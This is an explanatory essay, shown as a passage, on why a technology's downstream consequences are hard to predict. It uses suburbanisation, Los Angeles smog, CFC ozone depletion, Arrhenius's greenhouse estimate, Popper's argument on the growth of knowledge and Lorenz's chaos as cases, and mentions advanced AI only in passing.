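# Predicting the consequences of technologies: the limits, and what they mean for advanced AI

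## What does it mean to predict the consequences of a technology?

Predicting the consequences of a technology means stating in advance how the world will differ because people use it. Governments attempt this when they license a drug or fund a reactor, and economists and engineers attempt it when asked how a new machine will affect jobs or the air. Porter, in *Technology Assessment* (1995), traces the organised practice to the United States in the late 1960s, when reformers wanted to help Congress cope with technical proposals from the executive branch. They called it technology assessment, and in 1972 Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to carry it out. Joseph Coates, who led an early research programme on the subject at the National Science Foundation, wrote a definition that practitioners still use. Under that definition, as worded on the International Association for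 Impact Assessment's page *Technology Assessment*, such a study "emphasizes those consequences that are unintended, indirect, or delayed."

Consequences of that sort are hard to predict because a forecaster has to know how the technology works, how people will use it, and how nature and society will respond. That knowledge is scattered across many sciences, and some of it may not exist yet when someone has to decide what to do about the technology. People faced this difficulty with cars, chemicals and television, and those who build and regulate advanced AI face it now.

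### Capability, use and impact

A capability forecast concerns what a technology will be able to do, such as a battery storing twice as much energy per kilogram in ten years. A forecast of use concerns who will adopt the technology, how fast, and for what. An impact forecast concerns what will change because people use it, such as the price of electricity or the number of jobs at filling stations. People often switch from one kind of forecast to another without noticing, and a capability forecast can be accurate while the impact forecast is badly wrong. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024), cites a hospital that introduced a computer system for entering doctors' orders to reduce medical error. Patient mortality rose significantly afterwards because the system did not perform in real situations as its planners had anticipated.

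The ten-step procedure that Porter and his colleagues published in 1980 keeps some of these matters apart. Assessors describe and forecast the technology, and they separately describe and forecast the society that will receive it. They consider impacts only after that, asking in order "what might result?", "how much is likely?" and "so what?". Porter groups a technology's direct applications with its capabilities, but there is good reason to treat use separately, because it depends on people's habits at least as much as on the machine. A driver who switches from a petrol car to an electric one has to learn to manage a limited range and brake in a way that recovers energy, and may also have to change their idea of how a powerful car sounds. Andrews reports that researchers who study such habits expect diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users, to be slower than a simple comparison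 of the old and new machines would suggest.

### What the car did

People bought cars to travel faster, and they did travel faster. That is a direct effect. Suburbs and smog are downstream effects, meaning changes that follow from the use of a technology through one or more intermediate steps.

In rough outline, cars and fast roads produced suburbs by shortening the journey to work. Households could then live farther from their jobs without spending more time on the road, so demand for space shifted outward and builders followed it. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) measures how much of this American highways caused. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of central cities, within their 1950 boundaries, fell by 17%, while that of metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72%. Comparing cities with many and few highways would be misleading, because states also built roads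 in places that were already growing. Baum-Snow therefore used the number of highways planned for each city in a 1947 national plan, which was designed for trade and defence, to isolate the road-building that was not a response to local demand. He estimates that each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18%, and that central cities would have grown by about 8% without the interstate system.

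Even so, highways explain only about a third of the change in central-city population relative to the surrounding metropolitan areas. Baum-Snow mentions other research that points to crime, school desegregation and white residents' reactions to the changing racial make-up of cities. Wendell Cox, Peter Gordon and Christian Redfearn, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much did highways really matter for suburbanization?* (2009), put more weight on rising wealth and on a trend that began long before the interstates, with Americans already moving to "streetcar suburbs" at the end of the nineteenth century. Half a century after the event, economists still disagreed about the size of the effect, because a technology's consequence is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, and nobody can observe both. A forecaster in 1947 would have had to estimate that difference without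 being able to observe either.

Cars also contributed to smog, through chemistry rather than the housing market. Los Angeles had its first serious smog in July 1943, and city officials at first blamed a synthetic-rubber plant. By 1952 Arie Haagen-Smit, a biochemist at Caltech, had worked out that unburned hydrocarbons from car exhaust and industry react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form ozone. The car industry dismissed the finding. Nine years later the Air Pollution Foundation (1961), which was set up to help end the smog, named motor vehicle exhaust as its only remaining cause.

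In 1969, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote in *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response* that people begin to notice the significant effects of technologies such as cars, television, computers and farm machinery only after the technology is in wide use. By then it may be expensive to change, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. The panel defined "the automobile" broadly, to include the factories, dealers and service stations, the highway programme, the traffic police, and the law of liability and insurance. Many of the effects people attribute to the car come from that whole system, so a forecaster who knew everything about engines would still have missed most of them.

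### The arithmetic of a causal chain

Coates once drew up a half-serious chain of consequences from television to divorce. People who have entertainment at home go out less to clubs and bars, so neighbours stop meeting and become strangers. Strangers find it hard to unite over common problems and feel isolated, so family members come to depend on one another for most of their psychological needs. Spouses cannot meet such heavy demands, and some divorce. Each link is plausible by itself, but the whole chain is much less plausible because the probabilities of the links multiply.

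Take a chain of five steps, and suppose that a forecaster can give each step an 80% probability, on the assumption that the steps before it have happened. The probability that all five happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. With 90% at every step the figure is 59%. To be 80% sure of the whole chain, the forecaster would need about 96% at every step, a confidence that few people have earned about human behaviour.

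This calculation is easy to misuse. It gives the probability of one particular story, but a policymaker usually cares about the ending, which several stories may share. If three independent chains each have a 33% chance of producing the same effect, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 70%. Real chains are seldom that independent. If all three share a first step with an 80% probability and are otherwise independent, the figure drops to about 64%, still nearly double that for a single chain. Coates's joke illustrates the same point, perhaps by accident, since his chains for the car and the refrigerator also end in divorce. The National Academies panel made the point seriously, describing consequences that spread in many directions and converge with others from distant sources. It warned that studying one technology at a time could miss the cumulative result. Its example was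 the migration to vast urban regions and the decay of the central city, which it attributed to a cluster of technologies and social policies.

Each step's probability also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Once families and shops have moved to the suburbs, a household is far more likely to buy a second car than it would have seemed before anyone moved. A forecaster who multiplies the earlier, lower figures will get too small a product. The forecaster also chooses how many steps to count. A sceptic can split a chain into fifteen links, give each 80% and reach 4%, but if the finer links are parts of the original five, their probabilities should rise to match. Multiplication is best used to check a persuasive story about one route to an effect. It is a poor argument that the effect will not occur, because another route may lead to it.

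### Judging a forecast

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. Andrews observes that meteorologists have become good at predicting tomorrow's weather but not next month's. The horizon at which forecasters lose their skill varies with the subject. For stock prices, most forecasters fail even one day ahead.

Many useful forecasts about technology are conditional, meaning that they predict what will happen if something else happens first. "If the city builds the ring road, its central population will fall by a tenth within twenty years" is a conditional forecast. Someone deciding whether to build the road also needs a forecast of what will happen without it, because the predicted consequence of the road is the difference between the two. If the city drops the plan, no one can check the first forecast directly.

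Checking a forecast also requires a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that the forecast must beat to show skill. For example, someone who predicts every day that it will not rain in a desert is nearly always right but shows no skill.

The standard way to score probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a rule that would not tempt forecasters to hedge or "play the system". The form of his score now in common use for yes-or-no events takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, squares the result, and averages over all the forecasts. For a forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance:

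- it rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- it stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse scores. If the true chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect an average score of 0.16, while one who says 100% can expect 0.20.

Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. His original scale runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are double the modern ones. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have scored no better than 0.42, by forecasting 30% every time. This baseline is generous, because nobody knows the best constant forecast beforehand. Forecasting 20% every time, a plausible guess from past climate, would have scored 0.44.

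Brier also compared stated probabilities with how often it rained over a longer series of 85 forecasts. The match between the two is called calibration. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it rained only about half the time when the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, so they needed to adjust their scale. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If someone forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are usually those near 0 or 1, if the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

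All this works well for rain, because a weather office makes thousands of forecasts and learns the outcome of each within days. A forecast that cars will empty the central cities is made only once and takes forty years to check, and no one can score it without an agreed meaning of "empty".

### Why action has consequences that nobody anticipated

The sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* remains the starting point for most later discussion. Merton wrote about deliberate action in general, which includes introducing a technology. He asked why such actions so often have results other than those intended, and he identified five causes.

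Ignorance is the obvious cause of unanticipated consequences, though Merton thought that writers relied on it too heavily as an explanation. Sometimes the relevant science isn't advanced enough, and sometimes finding out would take time and effort that people need for other things, so they must often act on information they know to be incomplete. Error occurs when the knowledge is available but people misjudge the situation or carry out the plan badly. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that an action that worked before will keep working after circumstances have changed.

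Merton used the phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" for cases where people want an immediate result so much that they do not consider what else may follow. An intelligent manufacturer with access to chemists can stay uninformed about exhaust fumes because they are intent on this year's sales. Basic values can have a similar effect. Someone who regards an action as a duty may decline to consider its results at all, and those results may then erode the values themselves. Merton's example was Max Weber's account of the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift make believers rich, and riches undermine thrift.

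A public forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because people act on it. Forecasts that do this are now called reflexive forecasts. Merton argued that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, and that this slowed the process Marx had predicted.

The right remedy depends on which of Merton's causes is at work. More research helps with ignorance, but it does little when a company would rather not know, and it may make no difference to people acting from duty. Merton also warned that people sometimes claim, once the results are known, to have intended them all along.

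### Unforeseen, unintended, unforeseeable

Writers often use "unintended", "unforeseen" and "unforeseeable" as if they were interchangeable. An unintended effect is one that nobody was aiming at, though people may foresee it. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and tells the patient not to drive because it causes drowsiness, which is expected but not intended. An unforeseen effect is one that the people making the decision did not anticipate, and as Merton pointed out, it may be welcome. An unforeseeable effect is one that they could not have anticipated with the knowledge and methods of the time.

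The consequences of the car fall on different sides of these lines. The American highway act of 1944, as Baum-Snow notes, does not mention local commuting, so it was hardly meant to empty the central cities. That effect was still foreseeable, at least in outline, because streetcars had already changed the edges of cities by making travel faster. In 1910, a diligent official could also have guessed that exhaust from many cars would foul the air in Los Angeles. But the official could not have predicted that sunlight would form ozone from hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, because chemists did not work out that reaction until around 1950. By 1952, the same effect was foreseeable for any sunny city that was about to fill with cars.

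A claim that an effect was unforeseeable therefore always needs to specify a date, and usually the resources available, since a national laboratory may be able to foresee an effect that a small firm cannot. Calling an effect unforeseeable also excuses the people who failed to foresee it. Merton's account of interest and error is a reason to ask, before accepting that excuse, whether anyone had tried to foresee the effect.

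## Why can foreseeing an effect require discoveries in several sciences?

The downstream effects of a technology usually pass through several sciences, and a gap in any of them can keep forecasters from foreseeing the result. A forecaster who reasons step by step from an action to its effect is limited by the least understood step. Forecasters missed the Los Angeles smog because of a single gap in chemistry. Similarly, an economist might know how many refrigerators people will buy, and a toxicologist might know what the coolant does to human lungs, but neither could foresee damage to the ozone layer from a reaction that no chemist had found.

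Multiplying probabilities along the chain does not help here, because nobody can give a probability to a step that has not occurred to anyone.

The limit applies to forecasts that reason from causes. People can also forecast from experience without knowing the cause, as when someone expects new roads to make a city spread out because streetcars did. A new chemical has no such record. Even when the knowledge needed to foresee an effect exists, people may still miss the effect because no one applies that knowledge to the question.

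### A safe refrigerant

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are molecules made only of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley developed them around 1930 to replace the toxic coolants then used in home refrigerators. They were non-toxic and hardly reacted with anything. *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) reports that demand grew by 10% a year from 1950 to 1975, as manufacturers put them into spray cans, car air conditioners, plastic foams and solvents for cleaning electronics. In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Molina (1996) later wrote in *Role of chlorine in stratospheric chemistry* that "it is their chemical stability that creates a global scale problem".

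Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, about 15 to 50 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would harm living things. Scientists in 1930 understood a good deal about ozone but knew of nothing that connected it to a leaking refrigerator. Rowland's account shows how long it took to make the discoveries that linked the two.

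| Piece of knowledge | Who supplied it, and when |
|---|---|
| Ozone high in the air blocks the sun's ultraviolet light | Hartley, 1881 |
| Sunlight both creates and removes ozone | Chapman, 1930 |
| Traces of a reactive gas can remove large amounts of ozone | Bates and Nicolet, 1950 (hydrogen compounds); Crutzen, 1970, and Johnston, 1971 (nitrogen oxides) |
| CFCs are accumulating in air all over the world | Lovelock, 1971 |
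| Chlorine can remove ozone in the same way | Stolarski and Cicerone, 1973 |
| Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere frees chlorine from CFCs | Molina and Rowland, 1974 |

Nobody could detect CFCs in ordinary air until James Lovelock joined a very sensitive detector to a gas chromatograph, a device that separates the gases in a mixture. For some compounds this improved sensitivity a millionfold. He found the CFC CCl₃F in western Ireland, even when the wind came off the Atlantic, and then in every air sample he took on a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971. The concentrations were only 40 to 70 parts per trillion, but the total in the atmosphere was roughly equal to all the CCl₃F that industry had ever made.

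Rowland heard of this result in 1972 and asked whether chemists knew enough to predict what would happen to the gas. Rowland's field was radioactivity and Molina's was laser chemistry, and neither had worked much on the atmosphere. They began with the processes that normally remove gases from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine in about an hour. Rain removes soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride in a few months. A reactive fragment called the hydroxyl radical (HO) attacks almost any molecule with a carbon–hydrogen bond. CFCs are transparent to the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, barely dissolve, and have no carbon–hydrogen bond, so none of these processes removes them.

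Laboratory studies had shown that CCl₃F absorbs ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 230 nanometres. Oxygen and ozone block that light higher up, so a CFC molecule has to drift to about 30 km, above 98% of the atmosphere, before the light can break it apart. To estimate how long this takes, Rowland and Molina used figures for vertical mixing that other modellers had fitted to rocket measurements of methane and other gases. They calculated an average lifetime of 40 to 60 years for CCl₃F and 75 to 150 years for CCl₂F₂, the other main CFC. Later measurements gave 45 and 100 years.

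The broken molecule releases a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can repeat the cycle, which makes it a catalyst. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone discovered this cycle in 1973 while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle.

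Even the size of the effect depended on a further reaction. A chlorine atom sometimes reacts with methane instead of ozone, forming hydrogen chloride. If the chlorine stayed in that form, each atom would destroy about 1,000 ozone molecules. But hydroxyl radicals free the chlorine again, and *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995) puts the total at about 100,000. Someone who knew everything else but missed the hydroxyl reaction would have underestimated the damage about a hundredfold.

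In 1969, the year the National Academies panel called for better assessment of new technologies, atmospheric scientists met in Heidelberg. One of them, Dütsch, described the chemistry of the stratosphere with 17 reactions among compounds of hydrogen and oxygen, which he called the "only reactions that are of importance under stratospheric conditions". None involved chlorine, so if Congress had asked the best specialists that year whether CFCs threatened the ozone layer, they would probably have said no.

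### The forecast that missed the ozone hole

Rowland and Molina calculated that if emissions continued at their 1972 level, the ozone layer would eventually lose 10% or more of its ozone, and more if emissions kept growing. They recommended a worldwide ban. Sceptics doubted that a gas 4.7 times as heavy as air could reach the stratosphere. In 1975, two research groups sent up balloons to collect samples, and the amounts of CCl₃F at each height closely matched the calculation.

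Then, in May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a huge loss of ozone had already occurred in a region where nobody expected it. In the 1960s, the October average over their station at Halley Bay was 300–320 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead. By 1984 it had dropped below 200. The average for 1989–1999 was 53% lower than for 1956–1966.

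The 1974 model could not have predicted this, whatever chemistry it contained, because it represented only height. It averaged over latitude and longitude, so it could not represent Antarctica separately. The model also lacked the necessary chemistry. The second step of the chlorine cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce over the poles in winter and early spring. Most chlorine there was also expected to be bound up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone and scarcely react with each other as gases. Based on the chemistry known at the time, polar ozone seemed fairly safe.

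Clouds change this. Through the dark Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds traps the air, and the temperature falls below about −78 °C, cold enough for clouds of water and nitric acid to form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react quickly:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas escapes from the cloud, and the first spring sunlight splits it into chlorine atoms. There are so few free oxygen atoms that the ordinary cycle would still stall. But with this much chlorine about, ClO molecules begin to react with one another:

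ClO + ClO → ClOOCl

ClOOCl + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

Each of the two chlorine atoms then destroys another ozone molecule, and the cycle needs no free oxygen atoms. Luisa and Mario Molina proposed this cycle in 1987. Molina cites an analysis of aircraft measurements that attributed about 75% of the Antarctic ozone loss to it and the rest to a similar cycle involving bromine. On 23 August 1987, the aircraft found that the polar air was already full of ClO while the ozone was nearly intact. By 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone at that altitude had gone.

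Some of these findings predated Farman's report. Researchers published satellite sightings of the polar clouds in 1982. In 1984, Rowland's colleague Sato noticed that chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride reacted very fast on the walls of laboratory vessels. But Susan Solomon and colleagues did not propose that the clouds were freeing the chlorine until 1986, after the hole had been reported.

The 1974 forecast was therefore badly wrong about where ozone would disappear and how fast, although the accompanying advice to stop releasing CFCs was sound. The error made the danger look smaller and more distant than it was.

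### Arrhenius and the growth of coal

Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, handled the physics of carbon dioxide well for his time but misjudged how fast people would burn coal.

Arrhenius's 1896 calculation of the greenhouse effect, which he made to explain the ice ages, drew on several sciences. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, traces it to the Stockholm Physics Society, where physicists, chemists, geologists and meteorologists met every fortnight. Nobody could yet measure in a laboratory how much of the earth's heat the air absorbs, so Arrhenius used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's observations of heat from the full moon. The moon's rays cross more air when it is low in the sky, so Arrhenius could compare different angles to work out how strongly water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb them. Crawford thinks the project would have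 failed without Langley's data. Arrhenius also relied on the geologist Arvid Högbom for the history of carbon dioxide.

In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), Arrhenius calculated by latitude and season how much temperatures would rise if carbon dioxide doubled. The yearly averages run from 4.95 °C near the equator to 6.05 °C between 60 and 70 degrees north. Weighted by area, they come to about 5.4 °C, though writers often give his result as about 5 °C. He also found that each further doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming. In his 1908 book *Worlds in the Making*, he lowered the figure to 4 °C per doubling. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2001 range, which History of Information compares with the 1896 estimate, was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Some of the closeness between his estimates and that range may be luck, because he assumed that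 clouds, winds and ocean currents would stay the same.

The section on carbon dioxide's sources in Arrhenius's 1896 paper suggests that he was not predicting global warming from coal, though the paper is sometimes described that way. It quotes Högbom's estimate that the world burned 500 million tons of coal a year, which added about a thousandth of the amount of carbon dioxide already in the air. Högbom thought that the weathering of rocks removed about as much, and that the industrial source was "of a temporary nature".

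By 1908 Arrhenius took coal's effect on the air more seriously. He wrote that the world burned about 900 million tons a year, enough to increase the air's carbon dioxide by one seven-hundredth, and that the sea absorbed about five-sixths of the added gas. He thought industry might change the air "to a noticeable degree in the course of a few centuries".

He did not show how he arrived at a few centuries, but his figures allow a check. If a sixth of the yearly addition stays in the air, carbon dioxide rises by 1/4,200 a year, or about 7% in three hundred years. That fits his phrase, provided that coal burning stays constant. A footnote on the same page shows that it was doing nothing of the kind. It had grown from 510 million tons in 1890 to 890 million in 1904, or about 4% a year. If that growth continues, the share added after *t* years is roughly

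(1/4,200) × (e^(0.04*t*) − 1) / 0.04

which reaches 7% after about 64 years and 25% after about 94, in the late 1990s. NASA Earth Observatory reports an actual rise of about 25% and calls it much faster than Arrhenius first predicted. The match is partly accidental, since the growth of coal later slowed, oil and gas made up the difference, and the sea took up a smaller share than he supposed. Still, the simple baseline that the trend continues would have served him far better than the one he seems to have used.

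Arrhenius had the growth figures and remarked that coal burning was "rapidly increasing", but he had no reason to think that such growth could last for a century. None of the disciplines that Crawford lists in the Stockholm society studied that question. He also misjudged whether the result would be welcome. According to NASA Earth Observatory, he suggested that more carbon dioxide could make climates more even and help to feed a larger population.

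### Undiscovered, unconsulted, unmeasured

These two histories involve several kinds of missing knowledge, which have different remedies. Some of the knowledge did not exist anywhere. Before 1973, neither a literature search nor an expert committee could have found the chlorine cycle. More research on the stratosphere would have made the discovery more likely, but nobody could have scheduled it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally that nobody can predict what science will discover.

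Other knowledge already exists, but in a field that the forecasters have not consulted. This was true of the polar clouds and Sato's reaction in 1984. It was also true of Högbom's work on carbon dioxide, which Arrhenius summarised and translated from Swedish because he doubted that most of his readers could get hold of it. Bringing people together is easier than making discoveries, as the Stockholm society shows, but somebody has to suspect a connection before they know whom to invite. Before the Antarctic losses appeared, a specialist in ozone had little reason to consult an expert in reactions on ice.

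Foreseeing an effect can also require measurements that nobody has made. Lovelock recalled building the equipment for his voyage for a few hundred pounds, so cost can hardly explain why no one had done it sooner. When Rowland and Molina published their prediction, nobody had measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. The ozone hole was easier to recognise because the British had been taking readings at Halley Bay since 1956, in preparation for an international research year, and so had decades of normal Octobers to compare with. No similar record existed for ultraviolet light at the ground, and although chemists can later find a reaction they missed, nobody can go back and measure the sunlight of past decades. Rowland noted in 1995 that, without well-calibrated measurements over several decades, scientists could not compare the long-term trend in ultraviolet light with that of ozone.

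Collecting data is not always enough either, because researchers can miss evidence that is already in their records. Observers at Arosa in Switzerland had measured ozone since 1931, but in 1985 the statistical studies of northern stations showed no significant loss. Ozone varies much more from year to year in late winter than in summer. In 1986 Neil Harris and Rowland began to examine the Arosa figures separately for each calendar month, and they found that several autumn and winter months had had significantly less ozone since 1970.

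### Could people have been careful without the chemistry?

People could have been suspicious of CFCs without knowing how they destroy ozone. By 1971, Lovelock's readings showed that nearly all the CCl₃F ever made was still in the air, that it had spread across the world, and that no known process was removing it. Even in 1930, a chemist could have reasoned that a gas that reacts with nothing would be hard to get rid of. A cautious government might have limited production, or at least funded research into where the gas was going.

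The gas's persistence supports a useful conditional forecast that if it turns out to be harmful, the harm will be worldwide and will last for generations. With an average lifetime of 100 years, about 61% of the CCl₂F₂ in the air when releases stop is still there fifty years later, and 37% after a century. Anyone who knows the lifetime can calculate this without knowing anything about ozone. Whether this forecast justifies restricting a useful product depends on how much weight one gives to precaution.

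Governments also acted before the chemistry was complete. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. In September 1987 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Molina points out that the Antarctic expeditions were then only beginning to gather the evidence that would settle the cause of the ozone hole. Once they had that evidence, countries agreed on a full phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992. But even the first restrictions came after the 1974 prediction, which had specified a mechanism and passed its first test.

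General warning signs are also easier to recognize in hindsight. Lovelock knew that CFCs were persistent and had spread across the globe, yet in 1973 he wrote in *Nature* that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard" (quoted in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*). A substance that reacts with nothing seems harmless as well as permanent. The same facts became a cause for concern only when Rowland asked where the gas would end up.

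Such signs also don't show which substances matter. CFCs carry both chlorine and fluorine into the stratosphere, but fluorine quickly forms a very stable compound and has a negligible effect on ozone. Bromine, which arrives from other long-lived industrial gases, is about 50 times as destructive as chlorine, atom for atom. A rule based on persistence would treat chlorine and fluorine alike, and only chemistry could distinguish their effects. Chemistry also guided the choice of replacements for CFCs, because a molecule with a carbon–hydrogen bond mostly breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere.

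The warning signs could therefore have justified an investigation much earlier, and perhaps some restraint, but no one could have known from them to watch the ozone layer. Even a correct prediction of warming from carbon dioxide did not cause alarm. Arrhenius expected the gas to build up and warm the earth, and he thought people might be better off for it.

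## Could better science remove the limits altogether?

Chemists eventually worked out how CFCs destroy ozone, which no forecaster could have known in 1930. Philosophers, meteorologists and sociologists have given four main reasons to doubt that more discoveries like this would let forecasters foresee the consequences of every technology: later discoveries alter the outcome, small measurement errors grow, people copy one another, and people react to the forecasts themselves. Some of the evidence points to a limit in principle, which no amount of present-day science would remove, while the rest shows only that today's theories are weak or the data thin.

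### Predicting tomorrow's knowledge

Karl Popper's target was what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist could work out its future course. Marx was his main example. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper condensed his case into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out in roughly this form:

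1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him. A chemist who could state next year's discovery, along with the evidence for it, would have made the discovery this year. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor,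 human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To know today what answer it will reach tomorrow, a computer would have to finish tomorrow's calculation today. A faster computer might predict a slower one, but then nothing predicts the faster one, and a society contains both.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Similarly, even if forecasters understand a technology perfectly, its effects depend on later inventions that people combine with it and on remedies nobody has found yet. The faster people make discoveries, with or without help from AI, the sooner such a forecast goes out of date.

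The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents the wheel. MacIntyre limited the point to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could describe flying machines before anyone built a practical one, because the idea combined the familiar concepts of a bird and a machine.

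MacIntyre also appealed to a theorem by the logician Alonzo Church, who proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide, for every statement in a sufficiently rich mathematical system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concluded that nobody could ever write a program to predict even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gets every case right, but not a program that picks out some statements correctly or gives well-calibrated probabilities.

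### Forecasting discoveries without knowing their content

One reply to Popper is that his key premise is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now, but that doesn't establish that there will be any. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they are bound to miss some exam questions, since nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The students might know every answer. This is a fair logical objection to the short version of the argument, but it makes little practical difference, because the article accepts that people will probably keep discovering things nobody anticipated. That expectation rests on the history of science, which is reason enough for a forecaster to worry.

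Partial foresight is also possible. The same article mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set. An engineer in 1990 could have predicted that solar panels would keep getting cheaper without knowing which improvements would make them so. Popper answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that people confuse trends with laws. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He did not deny that trends are useful to know about. But a trend in price or performance is not enough by itself to predict a technology's impact.

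Forecasters can give probabilities too. Suppose that researchers in some field make a major discovery once every ten years on average, at random times. The probability of at least one in the next ten years is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

and over twenty years it is about 86%. An investor who funds many laboratories could use these figures. A regulator deciding about one chemical would get much less from them. Someone in 1930 who knew that chemists were 86% likely to learn something important about the stratosphere within twenty years would have had no reason to suspect refrigerators.

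Popper accepted conditional forecasts and thought that natural scientists mostly make forecasts of this kind. He argued that astronomers can predict an eclipse outright only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that modern society is none of these. He also wrote in the preface that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. For example, everyone who will be sixty in thirty years is already thirty, so a forecast of their number depends on new inventions only through its assumptions about death and migration. A forecast of how many of them will have jobs depends much more on inventions.

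With that qualification, Popper's limit is real but partial, and it tightens as the forecast horizon lengthens. MacIntyre at first went further, arguing in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that attempts to construct scientific explanations in the social sciences are bound to fail because their subject matter lacks the predictability such explanations require. Morrison (1972) rejected this in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, pointing out that if MacIntyre were correct, there could never be any social science. By the time of *After Virtue*, according to the summary in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, MacIntyre granted that modest social prediction is possible and even necessary for planning a life. He still listed four sources of unpredictability that he thought nobody could eliminate: radical new concepts, decisions people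 have not yet made, the game-like character of social life, and pure contingency.

### Small errors and distant weather

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in a number from a printout, which gave 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The starting difference was about one part in 4,000, and the two runs matched at first, but they drifted apart until they had nothing in common. This is sensitivity to initial conditions, popularly known as the butterfly effect. The simulation's equations were exact and contained no randomness, but they magnified the rounding error.

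If the error doubles every *d* days, then

error after *t* days = starting error × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and forecasters want ten more days of useful forecasts. The error would double five more times in those ten days, so the starting error must be 2⁵ = 32 times smaller. Twenty more days would need a starting error 1,024 times smaller, and thirty would need one about 33,000 times smaller. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. If errors doubled every five days, ten more days would need a starting error only four times smaller.

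On this calculation there is no final limit, only a steeply rising price. In 1969 Lorenz described something worse. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems as wide as a continent, and the small ones change faster, so small errors also grow faster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an error takes four days to spread from storms to continental patterns, two days to reach storms from the next size down, one day to reach that size from a smaller one, and so on. The total time is

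4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days

however tiny the motion in which the error began. Forecasters who measured finer and finer detail would get closer to eight days but never pass it. The physicist Tim Palmer called this the "real butterfly effect". *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) adds that for very small disturbances the random jostling of molecules becomes significant, so a forecaster would have to contend with noise even after measuring every eddy.

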